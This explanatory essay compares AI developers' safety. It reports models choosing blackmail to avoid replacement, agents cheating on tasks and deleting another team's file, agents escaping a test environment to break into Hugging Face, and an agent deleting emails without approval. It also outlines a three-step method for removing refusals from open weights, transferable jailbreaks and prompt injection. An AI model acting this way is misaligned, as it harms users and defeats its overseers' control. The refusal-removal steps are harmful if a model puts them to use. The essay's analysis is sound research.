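In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in prompt injection tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in the simulation. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

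CAISI had an interest in the result. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and its tasks include securing American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Political interest can't easily produce a gap between 94% and 8%, but the test set-up may have widened it. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' services. It could do this with DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are secret. Testers must have used an online service for those two, and extra filters there may have blocked some requests, which could explain part of the gap. The comparison is still fair for people who download DeepSeek's weights, because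 they run the models without such filters.

CAISI has also published results unfavorable to an American company, OpenAI. It ran models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that require a model to find a hidden piece of text. NIST reports that GPT-5 looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. CAISI found no such case among the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic models it tested. Four cases are too few to rank developers, but they show that a model can resist attackers well and still cheat.

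The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, tested Chinese and American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It set a yellow line (early warning) and a red line (intolerable risk) for each of several dangers. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The tests largely measured capability, so a careful developer with a very capable model might score worse than a careless developer with a weak one. The results predate the much stronger models of 2026.

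### Blackmail and cheating

In 2025, models from careful developers did no better than others on one well-known test of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models from several companies into a fictional scenario in which an agent can avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Anthropic had designed the test and published the results even though its own model tied for the highest rate. No developer yet knew that chat training was insufficient for agents, so applying it more carefully made little difference.

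By December 2026 the differences were much larger, at least for reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, runs 17 benchmarks on new models and collects the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

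Gray Swan tested 20 models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports further figures from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
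| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but chance can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Money can't explain much of it either, because Google is one of the richest companies in the world and its own models cover most of the range. "Flash" is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so some of the difference may come from size and some from work Google did between generations. In either case, Google knew how to train a model that cheats in 8% of runs and also had one on the market that cheats in most runs.

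The order changes for prompt injection. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate iAfrica reports. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use and has enough money for testing.

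Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron came last, which suggests that Nvidia got no special treatment. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train on them.

Safeguards that block most single attempts at misuse can still fail when someone keeps trying. In Gray Swan's test of help with biological weapons, single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be 52% against Astra (1 − 0.971²⁵) and 80% against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests will never work. But the tracker's results confirm that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A developer gains more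 from also watching for repeated attempts and closing the account than from slightly lowering the success rate per attempt.

Gray Swan regards cheating on minor tasks as a warning about how a model would act when the stakes are higher (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed practice environments supports this view. A low score is less informative than a high one, because a test with 25 scenarios would almost certainly miss a very rare disaster.

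### Grading the companies

Some organisations rate developers instead of models. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence until 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators that ranged from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with each expert covering the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

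| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three top companies are all rich, but so are Meta and xAI, which ranked fourth and seventh. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese company, ranked above xAI. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place and xAI has fallen from fourth. The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

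Of the last two columns, "Safety frameworks" covers what a company has written about managing catastrophic risk, while "Current harms" covers safety benchmark scores, the record of serious incidents, privacy and military work, among other things. Meta scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba on safety frameworks but lower than both on current harms. The current harms score isn't purely a measure of safety, since a company can lose marks for a defence contract, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat a framework as evidence of how a company's models behave.

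The index has other limits, most of which the institute acknowledges. Its staff can't check companies' claims and often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and answering is one of the indicators. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, although these are only two of the 37 indicators.

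In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written frameworks of 12 companies. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, and used 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

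Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without defining either word, and said they "may consider" a pause rather than committing to one. With such vague wording, a reader can't tell afterwards whether the company broke its promise.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment existed, and they warn that companies may not do what they write. A company may also do more than it writes. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments modest. The SaferAI and Future of Life Institute ratings don't independently confirm each other, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade companies' frameworks.

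Developers can also change their frameworks. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

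### Two disputes at OpenAI

The institute admits that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. Two disputes at OpenAI in October 2026 gave the public an unusually direct, though partisan, view of the company's culture.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, explained in *The Atlantic* on 3 October why he had resigned. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he mainly objects to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson thinks this makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. In the essay, which Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*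 quotes, he blames an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding outside testing and real-time monitoring. On 28 September, less than a week before the essay appeared, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also mentions a pause in training. The cancellation is evidence in OpenAI's favour, since the company gave up a product launch, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson's criticism, which was about how the company works between such decisions.

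The second dispute was over OpenAI's dismissal, around the same time, of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking anything.

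OpenAI says the three researchers it fired all broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders say that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

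In an open letter, the researchers said they had followed the company's working norms at the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They also denied being the source of a press leak, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, ensure its models can still be monitored, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The blogger thezvi, a critic of the company, points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI later announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

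Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals without seeing the evidence that OpenAI has kept private. But even if OpenAI had a good reason in these three cases, some employees will talk to outside auditors less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

Six weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test. A company can evidently produce a model that scores very well while its safety staff think its process is unsafe. Robinson's complaint is about whether the process will also work for much more capable models, which the score doesn't measure.

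### Does capability bring safety with it?

Rich developers also tend to have the most capable models, so people may credit a developer's care for an improvement that came from capability alone. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took many models' scores on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into one capability score per model. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. If there are *n* models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

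ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability mostly measures capability. If the correlation is near zero, the benchmark measures something else, and if it is negative, the problem gets worse as models become more capable.

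Several popular benchmarks for truthfulness and ethical knowledge correlated strongly with capability. Others, including some for bias and sycophancy, did not. More capable models also contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher truthfulness score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, and wanted safety researchers to focus on problems that scaling doesn't solve.

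A high correlation between capability and safety doesn't prove that greater capability made the models safer, since the companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety work. But capability does bring some safety benefits. A model that understands its instructions better will delete the wrong file less often, even if the developer wasn't trying to improve safety.

More recent results are mixed. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than weaker competitors in Gray Swan's test. But GPT-5 looked up the answers to CAISI's hacking exercises, which it could do only because it was good at using tools. Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o were not caught doing this. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a strong model but often failed to resist prompt injection, so resistance doesn't simply increase with capability either.

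The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models also increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a very capable model than for a simple one. If more capable models both behave better and are better at appearing well behaved, the correlation Ren and colleagues measured will overstate the gain in safety.

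### When hobbyists run frontier models

Three incidents involving OpenClaw in early 2026 show how differently the blame can fall when hobbyists build on frontier models.

In February, Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the scaffold had to compress the conversation history, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails, ignored the messages she sent from her phone, and stopped only when she reached the computer. The scaffold was mostly at fault because it kept the safety rule only in the conversation history. If the software had required her approval for each deletion, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

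In the same month, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for a person. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later said they had supervised it very little and had given it a personality file with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. The owner's instructions contributed to the attack and the scaffold allowed the agent to publish it, but the model also wrote a personal attack that a better-aligned model might have refused to write.

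The third incident was caused by a security flaw rather than misbehaviour by a model. Moltbook was a social network for OpenClaw agents, and its creator said that AI had written all of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, including about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. A developer who reviewed the code would probably have caught this ordinary mistake. Moltbook fixed it within hours of Wiz's report.

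In all three cases, a carefully built scaffold would have prevented or limited the harm, even with the same model. That agrees with the experiments on OpenClaw and its commercial variants.

A scaffold can also change how often a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the record marked the cheat as accepted, 94% copied it. If an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

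Vaid therefore gives a reason for caution about the low rates in Gray Swan's table, which come from agents working separately. Whoever connects the agents decides what they see of each other's work. A programmer could easily remove rejected cheats from the shared record without access to the model, but a hobbyist who had never heard of the problem would probably leave them in.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model sorted the reports by type and severity, and classed about 79% as involving no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% as severe. The project hasn't verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary edit, so the true share of severe cases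 may be lower.

### Removing the safeguards from open models

Owners of open-weight models can also change the model. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues published an easy way to do it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal activity.
2. Subtract the average activity for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The difference is a pattern that makes the model refuse.
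3. Edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern.

The method worked on 13 open models, which then rarely refused requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. It needs no new training, and hobbyists have since published many models altered this way.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer's care can achieve less, because refusals hardly slow down anyone willing to edit the weights. Refusals still protect ordinary users, and they matter to businesses that run an open model without modifying it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said these businesses want to know a model has reasonable alignment built in, iAfrica reports. CAISI found a huge difference between DeepSeek's refusals and those of American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss.

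Filtering the pretraining data is harder to undo, because an attacker then has to add information the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than other safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to do much of the safety work before training starts, whereas one that keeps the model on its own servers can add protection later.

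Criminals don't always need an altered model. WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that appeared in 2023, reportedly used an open model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found newer versions that ran on Grok and on Mistral's open model Mixtral. The Grok version sent requests to xAI's ordinary service with instructions to ignore the rules. The harmful intent comes from the criminals who use such products, but weak safeguards make their work easier.

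### Money, intent and capability

A developer may get a bad result because it lacks the resources to take more care, because it doesn't want to, or because its model is so capable that ordinary care isn't enough. These explanations are easy to confuse.

Lack of money may explain some of the hobbyists' failures, but it is a poor explanation for xAI's failing grade or for Nemotron's weakness to prompt injection. The tests and ratings suggest that many well-funded developers take less care than they could afford to.

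Intent is harder to measure, and critics often infer it from the result they want to explain. What a developer gives up for safety is better evidence. OpenAI gave up a launch when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic gave up customers when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Publishing a framework full of "may consider" is weaker evidence because it requires almost no sacrifice. Good intentions are also not enough, since Yue worked on alignment and had told the agent to wait, but that did not protect her inbox.

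Capability affects how much damage a given amount of carelessness causes. Suppose a hobbyist's agents cheat on half of their 10,000 tasks a day, and a frontier developer's agents cheat on 0.8% of 100 million. The hobbyist's agents cause 5,000 incidents a day and the frontier developer's cause 800,000. The frontier developer's system is more than 60 times safer per task but causes 160 times as many incidents because it is used so much more.

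More capable agents may also cause worse incidents. A weak agent with overly broad permissions can empty its owner's inbox, but it probably could not have carried out the Hugging Face break-in, which required agents that could steal credentials and use them against another company's servers. As hobbyists gain access to models with those skills, by paying for them or downloading them, their poor scaffolds will become more dangerous even if the quality of their work stays the same.

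## Why does one method stay dominant, and does that help safety?

Claude, Grok, DeepSeek's models and hobbyists' OpenClaw agents all depend on large neural networks. That method may be dominant because it works best, but people also improve a method by using it, so a popular method can stay ahead of one that would have done better with the same attention. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it is the safest method available.

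Researchers who work on a method write software for it, learn which tricks help, train students and persuade companies to build suitable hardware. The next researcher gets results sooner with that method than with a neglected one, so they choose it and add to its lead. This research momentum becomes lock-in when nobody would gain by switching methods alone, even if everyone would gain by switching together.

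### How an early lead settles the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for many adopters, who arrive in random order. Half the adopters (type R) initially prefer A, and the other half (type S) initially prefer B. Each adopter picks whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment and keeps it.

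In a simple version, *a* people have already adopted technology A and *b* have adopted technology B. Each technology has a basic payoff of *u*, plus *r* for each adoption, and people get an extra *g* from their favourite.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | u + g + r·a | u + r·b |
| Type S | u + r·a | u + g + r·b |

At first each type chooses its favourite, so A's lead rises or falls with each arrival, like a running count of heads against tails. If the lead grows beyond *g/r*, A gives a higher return even to type S, and everybody chooses A from then on. B wins in the same way if it gets ahead by the same margin. With enough arrivals, the lead will pass one limit or the other, so one technology is certain to win, but an observer can't tell which from people's preferences alone.

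Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses figures adapted from Arthur's. Each adopter's favourite technology starts at 10 points and the other at 8, and each technology gains 1 point for every 10 adoptions. The starting gap, *g*, is therefore 2 and the gain per adoption, *r*, is 0.1, so once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, everyone chooses it. From an even start, it takes 441 adoptions (21²) on average for one technology to get that far ahead. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), also covers types of adopter that differ in how strongly they prefer their favourites. If A needs a lead of 20 to win everyone over and B needs a lead of 40, A wins about two thirds of the time (40/60).

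Neither technology is better for everyone in that example. Arthur also considered a case with one kind of adopter, in which B starts badly but improves faster:

| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. Each adoption of A makes it slightly better and leaves B at 4, so every later adopter chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

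The subsidy needed to get people to use B also grows as more people adopt A. At the start, a sponsor would have to make up the difference for the first 20 adopters, a total of 63 points. After 90 people had adopted A, the sponsor would have to do so for 50 adopters, a total of about 383 points.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that foresaw B's potential would cover those 63 points itself. It could sell B below cost at first and raise the price later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology. Puffert replies that people can rarely see such a table in advance, and may be locked in before they learn what the alternatives could have done.

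Even perfect foresight might not help a safer method of building AI. The model's payoffs include only the adopter's gains. A developer that switches to a safer method bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. A sponsor would therefore struggle to recover the 63 points by charging customers more.

### Why light-water reactors won

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because engineers in the 1950s had many reactor designs to choose from, and the choice affected public safety. Most of the world's power reactors now use the light-water design, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that people considered light water inferior to its rivals. He attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily.

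The Navy wanted engines for submarines. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor could be very compact, and sailors already knew how to run water systems. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, sailed in January 1955. When the government cancelled a similar reactor for an aircraft carrier, engineers turned the project into Shippingport, the first commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. In the 1960s American manufacturers sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, to win orders. These manufacturers paid to get a technology started, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, but they backed the light-water design, which was already ahead.

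Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) concludes that light water reactors blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* similarly argues that dependence on these reactors kept engineers from developing a safer one, even after severe accidents.

Others think light water won on merit. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, attributes its success to excellent, stable performance at early plants such as Yankee Rowe, while most of the more exotic reactors struggled. The Navy had also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, but leaks forced it to run less efficiently, and the Navy eventually replaced it with a water reactor. Cowan's supporters could answer that light water performed well because the Navy had already paid to solve its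 problems.

By 1965 Britain had built more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined, and all of Britain's used gas-cooled reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, which accepts Cowan's account, says gas-cooled designs seemed poised to dominate at first. Their early lead in numbers was evidently not enough to make them dominant. Britain then chose an advanced gas-cooled design over light water. According to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, the first reactor of this kind at Dungeness B started up 13 years late and four times over budget. But builders finished the last two stations of the series in eight years, one of them within 5% of its original cost estimate. The design became much easier to build once a single company was in charge and could reuse a common plan.

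Some of the decisions were also more deliberate than Arthur's "small events". *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, a Physics Today article by a former Los Alamos employee, blames one official, Milton Shaw, for directing the American civilian programme towards a single goal, the liquid-metal fast breeder reactor. Touran agrees that Shaw closed at least three fairly promising programmes to make room for it.

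Economists also disagree about whether builders learned much from experience, which Cowan's account requires. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* uses France as an example of "negative learning", in which costs rise as experience grows. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* responds that earlier studies overestimated the rise, and that French builders did learn when they built the same size and type of reactor again. AI developers rarely build the same model twice, so they may learn less from each one than the popularity of their method suggests.

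The reactor history is good evidence that a military need can shape a civilian industry for decades. It is weaker evidence that the industry missed a safer design, because most of the alternatives never had a comparable trial.

### How momentum works in AI

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its other merits. Researchers had many of the main ideas behind today's neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks ran slowly on ordinary processors. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at doing many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

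The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* suggests that other AI techniques might have prevailed without those chips. Chip companies now design their products for neural networks, and researchers rely on shared programming tools, mainly PyTorch and TensorFlow, which began at Facebook and Google. Someone whose idea needs a different kind of calculation can't use most of this hardware and software. One such idea is neuromorphic computing, which imitates brain cells directly in hardware. According to *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), so few people work on it that it lacks standard methods and benchmarks, and it can put off young researchers because they would have to learn several fields at once.

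Spending also helps keep the dominant method in place. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors they expected to make about $500 billion in combined capital investments that year, much of it in data centres and the chips inside them. A company that has bought those chips has a strong reason to prefer research that uses them.

The OECD essay also describes a study by Joel Klinger and colleagues of about 100,000 AI papers. The range of topics grew from the late 2000s, then stagnated and began to shrink in the mid-2010s, even though researchers were publishing far more papers. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, and other researchers cited the companies' papers more often. Some of the most prestigious universities, which often collaborate with companies, also worked on a narrower range than their size would suggest.

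The data end in 2020 and cover only published work, and the study can't show that companies caused the change. The narrowing may also have been efficient, because if researchers had found the best approach, abandoning the others would have saved effort. The OECD essay accepts this possibility but argues that it is risky to put most AI research into one family of techniques with known weaknesses.

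AI's history is a reason to doubt that the present lock-in is permanent. Jensen and colleagues point out that symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each dominated the field before giving way to something else. Each looked like the final stage, partly because its supporters talked about what it could do, and its limits became visible only later. Neural networks themselves lost the hardware lottery for decades, until hardware that suited them became available. According to Arthur's working paper, a rival can survive beside a dominant technology if the dominant technology's payoff stops rising with use. But earlier paradigms never had hundreds of billions of dollars of specialised equipment behind them, and neural networks are still improving.

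People interested in AI safety have tried to find examples of lock-in within AI research, and doubted most of the ones they found. In one online discussion, a participant suggested the programming language Python. Another language, OCaml, checks programs more strictly and would prevent some errors, but AI researchers have too much Python code to switch easily. The participant thought it very unlikely that staying with Python would ever cause a catastrophe.

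The participant's other example was the habit of writing a reward by hand for each task. Researchers might get used to patching bad rewards and neglect safer methods, such as learning the reward from people's judgements. The participant thought this example was weak too, because researchers would probably switch if a leading laboratory showed that the alternative worked better. They largely did when reinforcement learning from human feedback proved useful for chatbots. Developers have since returned to automatic scoring for many tasks, such as programming, because it lets them train more capable agents. Researchers can evidently switch techniques within the mainstream method quite quickly when the new one is more useful, but a more useful technique may be less safe.

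Another participant thought AI safety research was more likely than AI itself to be locked in. AI researchers might have arrived at neural networks in almost any history of the field, but safety researchers get little clear feedback and could have settled on quite different ideas.

### What safety researchers gain from a common method

When most developers use similar systems, a safety finding about one often applies to others. Attackers benefit too, since the technique for removing refusals also works on many models. Findings transfer imperfectly, as the UK AI Security Institute's repeat of Anthropic's reward hacking experiment showed. A researcher without access to a frontier model can still learn a lot from a smaller one, but has to check the result on the larger model before relying on it.

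A dominant method also benefits from accumulated experience. Owners of light-water reactors made costly changes after a series of problems in the 1970s, and later improved operations until the plants produced more than 90% of their maximum output, as they do now. Neural network developers know about reward hacking, prompt injection and emergent misalignment because thousands of people have used and studied these systems. Developers of a new method would have to discover its equivalent problems themselves. Its first advanced system could therefore be more dangerous than a mature neural network, even if the method would be safer in the long run, much as Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors began with the troubled Dungeness B plant.

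A dominant method also makes surprises less likely. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, so governments and rivals can often see who could train one. Some rules depend on this need for computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a rule like that could miss a dangerous system built with a new method that needed much less computing.

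The main disadvantage is that people may never develop a safer method. Arthur warned that a small subsidy can't revive a technology that has fallen far behind. Britain's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is about 1/6,000 of the three American companies' planned investment for 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since early research needs much less money than data centres, and a promising result could attract more funding. Still, an alternative has to become roughly as useful as a frontier model before many companies will consider it, and frontier models keep improving.

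Lock-in therefore helps most if developers can learn to find and fix the mainstream method's dangers with practice. If the method is unfixable in Byrnes's sense, developers are gaining experience with a design that people will eventually have to abandon, and that experience makes it harder to abandon.

### When similar systems share a flaw

In late 2021 the French electricity company EDF found cracks from corrosion in safety pipes at one of its newest reactors. France had built its reactors in a few standard series, so inspectors looked for the same problem elsewhere and found it. In 2022 corrosion kept about a dozen of EDF's 56 reactors out of service. Standardisation helped the inspectors know where to look, but it also meant that one fault took away a large part of the country's electricity supply.

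AI systems can share flaws because their developers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar techniques and sometimes start from the same open model. In the 2025 blackmail test, for example, models from five companies showed the same fault, although the companies had trained them separately.

Attacks can also transfer between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The attacks worked up to 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. A shared method made the attack possible, but the developers' choices greatly affected whether it succeeded.

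Developers who use one AI model to check another get less protection than the second model's accuracy suggests, because models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

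Whether similarity raises the risk of catastrophe depends on how many systems have to fail. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of building a system with a dangerous hidden flaw:

| | Chance that at least one system has the flaw | Chance that all five have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are independent | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million |
| All five share any flaw | 2% | 2% |

If a single flawed system can cause a catastrophe, developers are safer all using one method, because there are fewer ways to go wrong. If the other systems could detect and stop a flawed one, using different methods is far safer. Real systems lie between these two cases. People who hope that AI systems will guard against each other need the second kind of safety, and the mainstream method provides less of it than the number of competing companies suggests.

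### Could a small project overtake?

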